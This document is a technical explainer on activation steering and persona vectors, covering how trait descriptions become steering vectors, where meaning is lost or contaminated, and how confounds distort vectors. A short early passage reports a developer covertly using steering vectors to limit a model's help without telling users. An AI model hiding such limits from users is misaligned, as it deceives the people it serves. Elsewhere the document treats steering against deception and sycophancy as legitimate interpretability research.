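# How Faithfully an Activation Direction Implements a Written Behavioral Specification

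## What is turned into what, and where can the meaning change?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the numbers the model computes internally while it writes. The model's weights and the user's prompt stay unchanged. Chen and colleagues published a version called "persona vectors" in 2025, which many researchers have since copied. It starts with a plain-English description of a trait, such as caution about risk. Software turns the description into example conversations, turns those into a vector, and adds the vector to the model's internal numbers during later conversations.

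*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses of persona vectors: steering a model's output, monitoring changes in its traits during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and filtering unsafe training data. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) uses them to forecast a custom chatbot's personality from its setup instructions, before anyone has talked to it. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes adding vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" to an earlier version of the model, which then deliberated more and took fewer destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. In June 2026, Anthropic named steering vectors among the methods of a safeguard in a released model, Claude Fable 5, that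 was meant to limit the model's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic dropped the hidden version within 48 hours, after a strongly negative reaction.

These uses assume that the vector's effect matches the description. The difference between the two is the fidelity gap, which has two parts. Loss is any part of the description that the vector does not implement, and contamination is content in the vector that is not in the description. In an invented example, the description reads "weighs downsides heavily and prefers a guaranteed outcome to a gamble". With the vector added, the model mentions downsides in every answer, but it still picks the gamble when offered one and has started writing in numbered lists. The missing preference for guaranteed outcomes is loss, and the numbered lists are contamination.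 Counting only mentions of downsides would miss both problems.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so "bank" ends up with a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vectors along the way are the model's activations, and in current models each often has more than a thousand numbers, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026).

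Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Steering edits this total in the same way, by adding a vector to it.

An activation is a point in a space with very many dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. The belief that some directions have meanings goes back to vectors for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to whole models. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal statement of it:

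h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept that the activation encodes. If this held exactly for every trait, we could make a model more cautious just by adding more of the caution vector.

The linear representation hypothesis does not hold for every feature. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, language models represent the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak version survives partly because it is hard to falsify. Evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or later models. Lee and colleagues also find that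 much of the literature, including work on steering, assumes the hypothesis without testing it.

In one case from the survey, researchers trained a small model on move lists from the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations with linear probes, which are classifiers that look for a single direction. Probes for black stones against white stones reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% with the same board and model. Someone whose written description used "black" and "white" would have concluded that the model had no clean direction for what was on the board.

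Directions can also overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that a model could store exponentially more features than it has neurons. When there are more vectors than dimensions, the vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so moving along one also moves slightly along others. Braun gives the standard example from word vectors: "programmer" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "homemaker". Some contamination could therefore remain even if the examples used to build a vector were flawless.

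### From a description to a vector

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes the raw materials for a persona vector for risk appetite, so we can follow a single trait through the procedure. The paper simplifies the original procedure in some instructive ways.

The procedure starts with system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation to set how the model behaves. In the original method, another language model uses the trait description to write five pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. Kocielnik and colleagues instead inserted their description into five fixed templates. The prompts on one side describe the model as "drawn to uncertainty and large uncertain gains", and those on the other describe it as "drawn to certainty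 and guaranteed outcomes".

When a description is turned into prompts, much of the possible change in meaning comes from the choice of opposite. For empathy, the prompt-writing model that Karny and colleagues used produced a negative prompt asking for "detachment, focusing only on facts and dismissing their emotional state as irrelevant". But focusing on facts isn't inherently opposed to empathy. A vector computed from this prompt and its positive counterpart runs from facts-only detachment to compassion, so adding it could plausibly push a model away from facts as well as toward warmth.

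*PERSONA* (2026) swapped the model that writes the prompts and found that steering stayed effective on a personality benchmark, even when a compact open-source model wrote them. This suggests that changes in wording don't weaken steering much. It is weaker evidence that the vectors keep the same meaning, because Braun compared seven ways of phrasing the training prompts and got vectors that pointed in distinctly different directions but performed about equally well.

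In the original recipe, the writing model next produces forty questions that give the trait a chance to show, half of which are set aside for testing. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit that reuses the recipe, gives the instruction as forty diverse, self-contained questions of varying length that must each still make sense "if shown alone on a blank page". The target model answers each question ten times under each system prompt, so twenty questions and five prompts give 1,000 answers on each side. A judge, another language model with a written rubric, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Answers that are incoherent, or that fall on the wrong side of 50 for the trait, are discarded.

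When prompts are turned into responses, the target model's responses determine how the trait is expressed. Asked about a looming deadline, the risk-seeking version of Qwen2.5-7B (an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters) replied "Bring it on!", while the cautious version promised to be methodical and structured. These answers differ in tidiness as well as appetite for risk. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to their questions, which they borrowed from work on the Big Five personality traits and which ask about planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks. As a result, a contrast meant to capture risk also captured conscientiousness. They also left out the judge, so the averages on both sides included replies in which another model, OLMo-3-7B, objected that as an AI it has no personal experiences. A judge could have removed those replies, but it would probably have kept the tidy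 answers, since an answer can show the intended trait along with another one.

The surviving answers then become numbers. For each one, the software records the activations at a chosen layer and averages them over the tokens of the answer. The vector is the difference in means:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

where h⁺ stands for the averaged activations of answers showing the trait and h⁻ for those of answers showing its opposite. Kocielnik and colleagues call this the de facto standard for building steering vectors, and its appeal is easy to see. Whatever the two sides share, such as English grammar or the topics of the questions, cancels out. Whatever differs between them on average stays, whether it is the trait or a confound such as answer length.

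Averaging hundreds of answers into one vector also loses detail. If caution shows up as declining a bet in one answer and as asking for more information in another, the vector blends the two without recording when each is appropriate. A person also can't reliably tell what the vector will do by reading the answers. The risk-seeking answers in the example read as disorganised, yet adding the resulting vector raised the models' self-ratings of conscientiousness and their scores on every other personality scale.

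Published versions of the recipe differ considerably in scale and in where they read the activations. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a similar method to whole characters, such as a robot, and generates 1,200 answers for each.

| Recipe | Prompts and questions | Answers | Filter | Activations read at |
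|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original persona vectors (2025) | 5 pairs; 40 questions, half for building | 10 per prompt and question | Judge, cut at 50 | Answer tokens, averaged |
| Karny and colleagues | 5 pairs; 40 questions | 400 in all | Judge, cut at 50 | Answer tokens, averaged |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 5 phrasings; 20 questions | 100 per persona | Judge, trait and coherence | Answer tokens, averaged |
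| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | 15 questions per instruction | About 200 kept per condition | Judge, cut at 50 | Last prompt token |
| *The Assistant Axis* | All combinations of prompt and question | 1,200 per role | Judge's rubric | Answer tokens, averaged |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | 5 template pairs; 12 questions | 120 per model | None | Answer tokens, averaged |

Each layer yields its own vector, so researchers have to choose a layer. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) follows common practice and uses one about halfway up the model, where earlier work had found steering most effective. It uses the same layer for all seven traits.

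### From a vector to behavior

Steering replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the dose, and a negative dose pushes toward the opposite of the trait. Its unit varies from study to study, so equal values of α in different papers do not mean equal pushes. Wu and Henriksson multiply the raw vector by 2, so the size of the push depends on how far apart the two averages are. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the vector to length one and state the dose as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. Kocielnik and colleagues measure the dose in standard deviations of the activations along the vector.

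The layers above the edit then process the altered activation as they would any other. For a small dose, calculus gives an approximation to the result:

change in outputs ≈ αJ(x)v

The outputs are the raw scores that the model assigns to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The Jacobian, J(x), is a table of how strongly each score responds to a small change in each number of the activation when the model is processing input x. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user asks where to put some savings, and J(x)v is 0.5 for the token "bonds". A dose of 2 raises that token's score by 1. In the middle of an adventure story, J(x)v might be −0.2 for the token "safe", and the same dose would lower that token's score by 0.4. Meaning can change in the last handover, from vector to behavior, because the same vector has different effects on different inputs.

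Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this dependence for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On any given input, the outputs were sensitive to only a few directions, and these changed with the context. The median effective number was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the available directions. The part of a vector outside the few that matter for that input has little effect on the output, so a trait can be lost at this stage even if every earlier step went well. In some contexts, adding a concept's own vector made words for that concept less likely.

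Context also limits what steering can produce at a given strength. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the model's top 2.5% of candidates. So at moderate strengths, steering mostly raised the probability of tokens the model might have chosen anyway. Shafran and Geva measure the probability of concept-related words over the next few tokens, which is much narrower than behavior across a whole answer.

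The approximation gets worse as the dose grows. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the omitted terms grow with the square of the edit, so doubling the dose roughly quadruples them. Under the formula, flipping the sign of α flips the sign of the effect, so whatever gets worse in one direction should get better in the other. Wu and Henriksson steered models as they wrote short answers to school exam questions and found many cases where quality fell in both directions. In Qwen3-4B, pushing toward the opposite of each trait lowered quality for all seven traits, and the push from "hallucinating" toward "factual" was among the most damaging. Quality falling in both directions suggests that the dose was too large for the formula to be a guide.

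The last step tests the vector on questions that were not used to build it. The steered model answers them, and the judge scores the answers against the trait rubric. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, use twenty neutral questions with ten answers each and report the steered score minus the unsteered one. Separate questions help detect a vector that works only on the examples it came from. They are less likely to reveal a misreading of the trait, because the automated pipeline described in *PERSONA* generates the rubric and the prompts from the same description. If the writing model treats empathy as the absence of facts in the prompts, it may do the same in the rubric, and the vector will then pass the test despite the error.

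## Which parts of a written trait can a single direction carry?

Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations whatever the user has written. Braun describes the ideal edit as a function that would turn any activation lacking the trait into the matching activation that has it, while preserving everything unrelated. Steering restricts the search for that function to a very small family of functions, those that add a constant vector to every activation.

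A constant push along one direction suits a description like "be more formal", which applies to nearly every sentence a model writes. It suits conditional descriptions much less well, and many of the traits people want are conditional. Even caution should depend on how much risk there is.

### Descriptions with a condition

Suppose we want a less sycophantic model, and the description reads "agree with the user only when the user is right". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the rest of the model computes one agreement score from the activation, w·h, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Steering changes the score to

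w·h′ = w·h + αw·v

The added term doesn't contain h, so it is the same for a true claim as for a false one. In a made-up example, the score is 4 for "the Earth is round" and 1 for a dubious opinion. Adding −2 lowers these to 2 and −1, so the model still affirms the fact but no longer endorses the opinion. This difference comes entirely from the starting scores, not from a condition in the vector. If an obscure truth starts at 1 and a popular myth at 4, the same change makes the model deny the truth and keep endorsing the myth.

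*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested a steering vector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using both sides of 25 topics, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". The vector was the average activation before disagreeing replies minus the average before agreeing ones. Adding it cut agreement with true factual statements by 20%. A test with only the false statements would have missed this, because the model almost never agreed with them even without the vector.

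Steering reduced sycophantic agreement much more than agreement with true statements. On matters of taste, the unsteered model would often agree both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Among statements that started with similar agreement rates, steering cut agreement by 89% on the sycophantic ones and 14% on the true ones. The vector overlapped about equally with the activations for both kinds of agreement, so Buchan suspects that the difference arises in later processing. Unlike the toy score, real models have nonlinear layers after the edit, so adding the same vector every time can have effects that depend on the input.

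This finding depends on a condition nobody chose, which is a problem for anyone who defends steering by saying that the finding is all a description needs. Buchan's main prompt told the model to talk like a friend in a casual conversation. Under a neutral prompt, sycophantic agreement was only 5% before any steering, leaving little to fix. Yet half the original dose now cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a 3% reduction under the friendly prompt. The neutral-prompt result comes from one model, and the method had too little effect on Mistral-7B to test the same thing there. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) has a similar example from free text, in which a model steered against sycophancy responded to an elementary mathematical truth by writing that it didn't "have the ability to disagree or disagree".

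Buchan's examples contrasted agreeing with disagreeing, so the condition was missing from the data as well as from the formula. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) sorted their examples by whether the user's claim was correct and built separate vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement. They compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen3-30B, the similarity fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25, and steering with one vector changed its own kind of agreement but had little effect on the other.

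The geometry here is stronger evidence than the main steering result. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions the model could answer, so before steering it agreed with essentially all the true claims and none of the false ones. Adding the sycophantic vector raised agreement with false claims. Agreement with true claims didn't change, but it was already at its maximum, so a general push toward agreement would have produced the same result. More persuasively, they also report separation on a harder benchmark without the filter, and after removing each vector's overlap with the others.

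The choice of layer may explain much of the disagreement with Buchan, who steered at layer 8. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a user's stated opinion enters the activations early and then biases the retrieval of the answer. A vector added before that retrieval acts before the model has worked out whether the user is right, whereas a vector added later can use that result.

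Even a well-placed vector may capture only part of what "sycophancy" means. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that flattery had its own direction, nearly perpendicular to those for both genuine and false agreement at every layer. A single vector could combine flattery and false agreement, but only in a fixed proportion. Chen, Ying and colleagues also found that different components handle a bare "Are you sure?" and a stated opinion. A vector may also capture something narrower than intended, such as a habit of choosing the option marked "Agree". *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reran its multiple-choice test with the options reversed to check for this.

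### Switching the vector on only when needed

An engineer could supply the missing condition separately, with a gate:

h′ = h + g(x)αv

Here g(x) is 1 when the input x calls for steering and 0 otherwise. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tried this on models that had answered a multiple-choice question and were then challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Ideally, a model would keep its right answers and reconsider its wrong ones. Without a gate, strong steering made Qwen3-4B less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy didn't change.

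Lee then applied the vector only where a gate classified the first answer as right, with the option of reversing it elsewhere. A perfect gate, given whether the first answer was actually right, raised accuracy by 6.9 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B. Gates that had to estimate this raised it by at most 0.4 and 1.0 points, even though they would rank a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time. Gating therefore moves the hard part of the description, detecting whether the answer is right, from the vector to a separate detector.

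To save compute, Lee ran these gate tests without letting the models reason before answering. But in unsteered tests, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers when it had 1,024 tokens for a reply and only 12% when it had 96. Steering might be more selective with longer replies, because the internal signals for caving and correcting also became more distinct.

Gating is easier when the condition is visible in the conversation, because recognizing that someone is busy takes much less knowledge than judging whether they are right. *PERSONA* includes a system in which the model reads a character's profile and current situation before each reply, then chooses a steering coefficient between −2 and +2 for each of the Big Five personality dimensions. In one scenario, a food-truck owner is invited to join a trade association while customers are queuing, and the steered reply sounds stressed, which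 fits the situation. The system won up to 91% of comparisons on the paper's own benchmark.

### Traits that steer well and badly

Conditions like these also arise outside questions of truth. In a rhyme, for example, the sound needed at the end of a line depends on an earlier word. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used the persona-vector recipe to build vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tuned the layer and dose for each one, so their first set of scores shows steering close to its best.

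In both models, the ten most effective traits included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten least effective in both included rhyme, screenplay format, conditional expressions, question-and-answer format, tweet style and third-person perspective. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that steering works best for traits that shape the whole output and for those that resemble how models usually write.

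The part about whole outputs has exceptions. Rhetorical questions and emphatic capitals appear in only a few places, yet they steered well, while third-person perspective runs through a whole text and steered badly. The part about familiar styles fits better with Shafran and Geva's finding that steering mostly raises the probability of tokens the model might have chosen anyway. It would also help explain why the same preference can work in one model and fail in another. Emoji steered well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

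The vectors were less dependable on new tasks. The researchers derived them from answers to general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, then applied them to summaries and emails. Expression of many traits fell, more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and header-based structure transferred poorly in both models, whereas tweet style became much stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, since the new tasks used a different judge and scale. Even so, a vector that works on general questions needs to be tested on emails before it is used for them.

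Many descriptions have several clauses, so it also matters whether vectors combine. Subbiah and colleagues tried several ways of applying two at once and scored both trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100:

| Method for combining two vectors | Qwen: traits | Qwen: coherence | Llama: traits | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
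| Apply at different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression compared with steering one trait at a time. With four traits on the writing tasks, most methods produced no expression of the preferences or scored below zero. Part of the loss comes from dilution, because averaging n vectors of equal length applies each at a strength of only α/n, or a quarter of α with four traits. Coherence rose as more traits were averaged, as we would expect from weaker steering. Raising α would restore each vector's strength, but the methods that kept both vectors at full strength were the least coherent.

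Personality traits may combine more easily. *PERSONA* held the "outgoing" vector at a fixed dose and varied "compassionate". Extraversion scores moved by no more than 1.2 points, while agreeableness rose by at least 5 points per unit of dose. The experiment covered only one pair of traits, and those two seem compatible.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with simple prompting on a wider range of targets, covering 50 behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for trait expression and prompting scored 87.9. For misaligned behaviors such as deception, the scores were 71.3 and 69.4. Steering did much worse than prompting on stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and worst on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift a disposition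 but can't supply knowledge. A Marie Curie vector might make the model sound like a scientist without adding facts about Curie's life.

The result for public figures seems reliable, because they also came last in the experiment that varied the dose. The rest of the ranking is less certain. In that experiment, stock characters and formatting peaked highest, and personality traits peaked lower. The study also steered only at layer 15, and its steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. Some of what looks like missing knowledge could be general damage from a badly chosen layer or dose.

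Low scores can also come from the model's training. In *PERSONA*, a dose of 2 raised carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2 but self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8. *PERSONA* attributes this resistance to safety training. Undesirable traits don't always resist steering, though, since Bas and Novak found power seeking and sycophancy among the easiest behaviors to amplify. The score for "dependable" went from 93.5 to 92.7, but the model was already so dependable that the test couldn't show whether the vector contained the trait.

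### Predicting success from the contrastive data

It would be useful to know which vectors will work before running the steered model. Each matched pair of examples gives a difference vector, d, and v is the average of these vectors. Braun measured how well the difference vectors agree by taking the cosine similarity of each d with v. Suppose one pair gives (3, 4) and another gives (3, −4). Both vectors have length 5, but their average is (3, 0), with length 3, because the second components cancel. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the average. If two vectors of equal length pointed in opposite directions, their average would be zero.

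Across 36 multiple-choice datasets in Llama-2-7B, those with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Individual differences were about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Their lengths varied by similar proportions in both groups, so the problem was mainly that they pointed in different directions. A single vector can represent little of a trait that takes a different form in each example.

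Bas and Novak tested whether a larger separation between positive and negative examples predicted better steering across their 50 behaviors, and it explained almost none of the variation (R² = 0.002). This doesn't necessarily contradict the link between agreement and steering, because the size of the separation doesn't measure how well the individual differences agree. An average difference of length 3 could come from consistent differences that all have length 3 and point the same way, or from inconsistent differences of length 15 that mostly cancel.

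The comparison has two other problems. Bas and Novak describe separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in the judge's trait scores in another, and the second isn't a geometric measure. They also predicted the average trait score in free text, which includes any of the trait the model would have shown without steering, while Braun predicted the change in preference between two fixed answers.

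Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a measure that accounts for both size and consistency:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (S⁺ + S⁻)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and S⁺ and S⁻ are the total variances of the activations on each side. The ratio can be low even when the two sides are far apart, if the examples on each side are widely scattered. Across 38 multiple-choice datasets, the correlation between the ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each of six models, and it held after controlling for dataset or layer. Average agreement with v correlated with steerability nearly as strongly.

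To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known feature direction. Vectors with a higher ratio tended to be closer to that direction (rank correlation 0.91). This is good evidence that scatter makes a vector miss its target, but the artificial data had only one systematic difference between the two sides, plus random noise. In real contrastive data, trait answers might also be consistently longer. The differences would then agree very well and the ratio would be high, even though the vector partly represented length. These statistics can therefore predict whether a vector will move the model, but they can't confirm that it represents the written trait.

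### Losses before the vector exists

Discarding a model's refusals can remove part of a described trait before any activations are averaged. Karny and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B to act out eight traits, including toxicity and hallucination, and discarded its refusals. They suggest that more frequent refusals for safety-relevant traits left fewer examples and may have made those vectors less faithful. The remaining answers might also be skewed. If a model refuses the most extreme requests and complies with the mild ones, those answers represent only a mild version of the trait.

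Karny and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened. They had another model write system prompts expressing each trait at five levels, then checked how well the vector's readings tracked the levels. The fit was weakest for hallucination (R² = 0.34) and moderate for sycophancy (about 0.56). Toxicity seems at least as likely to provoke refusals, yet it was among the traits with a strong fit (0.73 or more). Their other explanation, that hallucination is hard to elicit consistently, fits this pattern better. Reporting how many answers survive for each trait, and how extreme they are, would help distinguish the two explanations.

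The model that writes the contrasting prompts can also lose content. In the *PERSONA* test of different prompt writers, vectors for LLaMA-3-8B scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93 when successively smaller Qwen2.5 models wrote them. All four scores beat simple prompting, which scored 8.39, but the smallest Qwen2.5 model's prompts gave less than half the improvement over that baseline that Claude's did.

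Even equal benchmark scores wouldn't have meant that the vectors had the same content, as the comparison of seven prompt phrasings showed. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between the vectors from those phrasings. The lowest values partly reflect reading the activations at different tokens, but similarities between vectors read at the answer token still ranged from 0.25 to 0.86. A personality benchmark could give the same score to two vectors that both raise extraversion, even if only one of them also adds exclamation marks. *PERSONA* reports only the benchmark scores for its four prompt writers and doesn't compare their vectors.

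## How does unintended content get into the direction?

When one extraversion vector also adds exclamation marks and another doesn't, the examples are probably the cause, because a difference in means captures confounds as well as the trait. Simple arithmetic shows how far a confound can shift the vector away from the trait and why collecting more examples doesn't help.

### What the subtraction keeps

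Suppose each activation really is a sum of features, as the linear representation hypothesis would have it:

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ + noise

Each f is a fixed direction of length one, for caution, say, or for finance as a topic. Each a is the strength of that feature in one particular answer. Taking the average on each side and subtracting gives

v = Δ₁f₁ + Δ₂f₂ + … + Δₙfₙ + leftover noise

where each Δ is the average strength on the trait side minus the average strength on the other side. A feature disappears from v only if its Δ is zero. Both sides can contain a wide mix of long and short answers without harm, as long as the averages match.

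In an invented example, the cautious answers exceed the bold ones by 1.0 on caution. They are also more often about finance, which adds 0.8 on topic, and they run longer, which adds 0.5 on length. If the caution, topic and length directions are perpendicular, v has a norm of √(1.0² + 0.8² + 0.5²) = 1.37, and its cosine similarity with the caution direction is 1.0/1.37 = 0.73. Using the same mix of topics on both sides removes the topic difference, so the norm of v falls to 1.12 and the cosine rises to 0.89. The cosine stays below 1 because the cautious answers are still longer.

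The practical damage depends on how a study defines its dose. A dose of 1 of the raw vector adds 1.0 of caution, 0.8 of finance and 0.5 of length. If the researchers first scale the vector to unit norm, the same dose adds only 0.73 of caution, 0.58 of finance and 0.36 of length. The contaminated vector then looks weak as well as impure, and raising the dose to restore the caution also raises the finance and length.

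Collecting more examples reduces only the noise. Suppose the activations have 1,000 dimensions with a random scatter of 0.1 in each. With 100 answers per side, the noise has a length of about 0.45, and the direction's cosine with caution is 0.69. With 10,000 answers per side, the noise shrinks to about 0.045 and the cosine rises to 0.73, but adding more answers doesn't raise it further. Balancing the topics with only 100 answers per side gives a cosine of 0.83.

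In the persona-vector recipe, both sides answer the same questions, which partly protects against differences in topic. But the judge then discards some answers, and it may discard more from one side than the other on some questions. If a model refuses to be reckless about medicine but not about holidays, the remaining bold answers are mostly about holidays, while the cautious ones cover both. Keeping equal numbers of answers from each side for every question would restore the balance. Shared questions don't prevent differences in the tone, length or formatting of the answers, or in the wording of the system prompts. For example, only one side of Kocielnik and colleagues' risk prompts mentions "large" gains.

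### Planting a topic on purpose

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a topic confound and measured how much harm it did. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include words related to fishing and phrases about dog training. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single group.

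The basic vector was the average activation for the target concept minus the grand mean, which is the average of all the concepts' averages. A judge rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction, and for fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The basic vector scored 0.565 with the natural mix of topics and 0.306 with the skewed data, a drop of 46%.

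The vector's cosine similarity with the planted topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of its squared length (0.849²) lay along the topic. Even if all the rest had lain along a concept direction perpendicular to the topic, the vector's cosine similarity with the concept would have been only 0.53.

For comparison, the researchers used an oracle, a method with information that an engineer wouldn't normally have. The oracle knew the topic direction, u, and removed it:

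v′ = v − (u·v)u

This raised the score on the skewed data to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 from the natural mix, perhaps because the natural mix also contained some topic contamination. With only ten concepts, a gap of 0.018 is too small to support a conclusion. The large drop and recovery are much better evidence, because the experiment changed the mix of topics while keeping the concepts and the amount of data the same. The drop may be smaller for personality traits, since most AxBench concepts are subjects themselves and a stray topic may interfere with them more than it would with formality.

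### Using other concepts as a filter

Engineers usually won't know the confound's direction, so Xenos and colleagues also tried a projection that doesn't use topic labels. It uses examples of other concepts instead. If those examples vary a lot along some direction, the direction probably isn't specific to the target. The method computes

A = S(target) − r × average of S(others)

Each S is a matrix that gives the mean squared distance of a concept's activations from the grand mean along any direction, and r sets how heavily the method penalizes variation in the other concepts. The method keeps the k leading eigenvectors of A, which are the directions with the largest values of A, and discards the part of the target's vector outside their span.

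We can continue the invented example with mean squared distances for the three directions:

| Direction | Target | Other concepts | Difference when r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Topic | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Length | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With k = 2, the filter keeps caution and length and drops topic. The cosine with caution rises from 0.73 to 0.89, the same value we would get by balancing the topics. The filter keeps length because the other concepts' answers hardly vary in length. Lowering k to 1 would remove length too, but it would also remove part of any trait that needs two directions.

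On the skewed AxBench data, the projected vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, closing about 86% of the gap between the contaminated vector and the oracle. In a separate test, most of the benefit came from the first five to ten additional concepts. Someone building a single persona vector has examples of only one trait and its opposite, so they would need to collect examples of several other traits.

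Xenos and colleagues also tested the projection on the Big Five personality traits, without planting a confound. In three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the projection raised trait scores 5 to 9 points out of 100 above those from an ordinary difference in means. But they had tuned k and r separately for each trait. With k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, the gains were 4.9 points in Llama and 7.0 in Qwen, and Gemma's score fell by 0.7. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuning, and it's unclear how much of the rest comes from removing confounds.

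### Answer letters

Many steering studies build their vectors from multiple-choice questions, where the answer letter is a confound. If the trait answer is always "A", the vector will contain a push toward "A". The standard precaution is to shuffle the letters so that each one marks the trait answer half the time.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that shuffling the answer letters wasn't enough. They built vectors from 40 datasets with shuffled letters, using Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, and measured how fast the preference for the trait answer rose with the dose. The rate still depended on which letter marked the trait answer. A dataset about accepting a new goal steered better when that letter was B, while one about the model's awareness of what it is steered better when it was A. Where the answers were "Yes"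 and "No", steering usually worked better toward "Yes". For several datasets, steering lowered the preference for the trait answer on almost half of the inputs.

An average can hide an effect that depends on the answer's letter. If the preference for the trait answer rises by 2 per unit of dose when that answer is B and falls by 1 when it is A, the average is an increase of 0.5, which looks reasonable.

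Unbalanced data can't explain Tan and colleagues' result, because shuffling sets the average difference for each letter to zero. The vector may contain no overall push toward a letter but still have different effects depending on how the letters are arranged in the prompt. Or features may not simply add up, so that the model represents "agrees, and the answer is B" as something more than agreement plus B. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The same datasets tended to steer well in both models (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that the cause lies partly in the data. But each behavior had only one dataset, so some behaviors may be harder to steer whatever the dataset.

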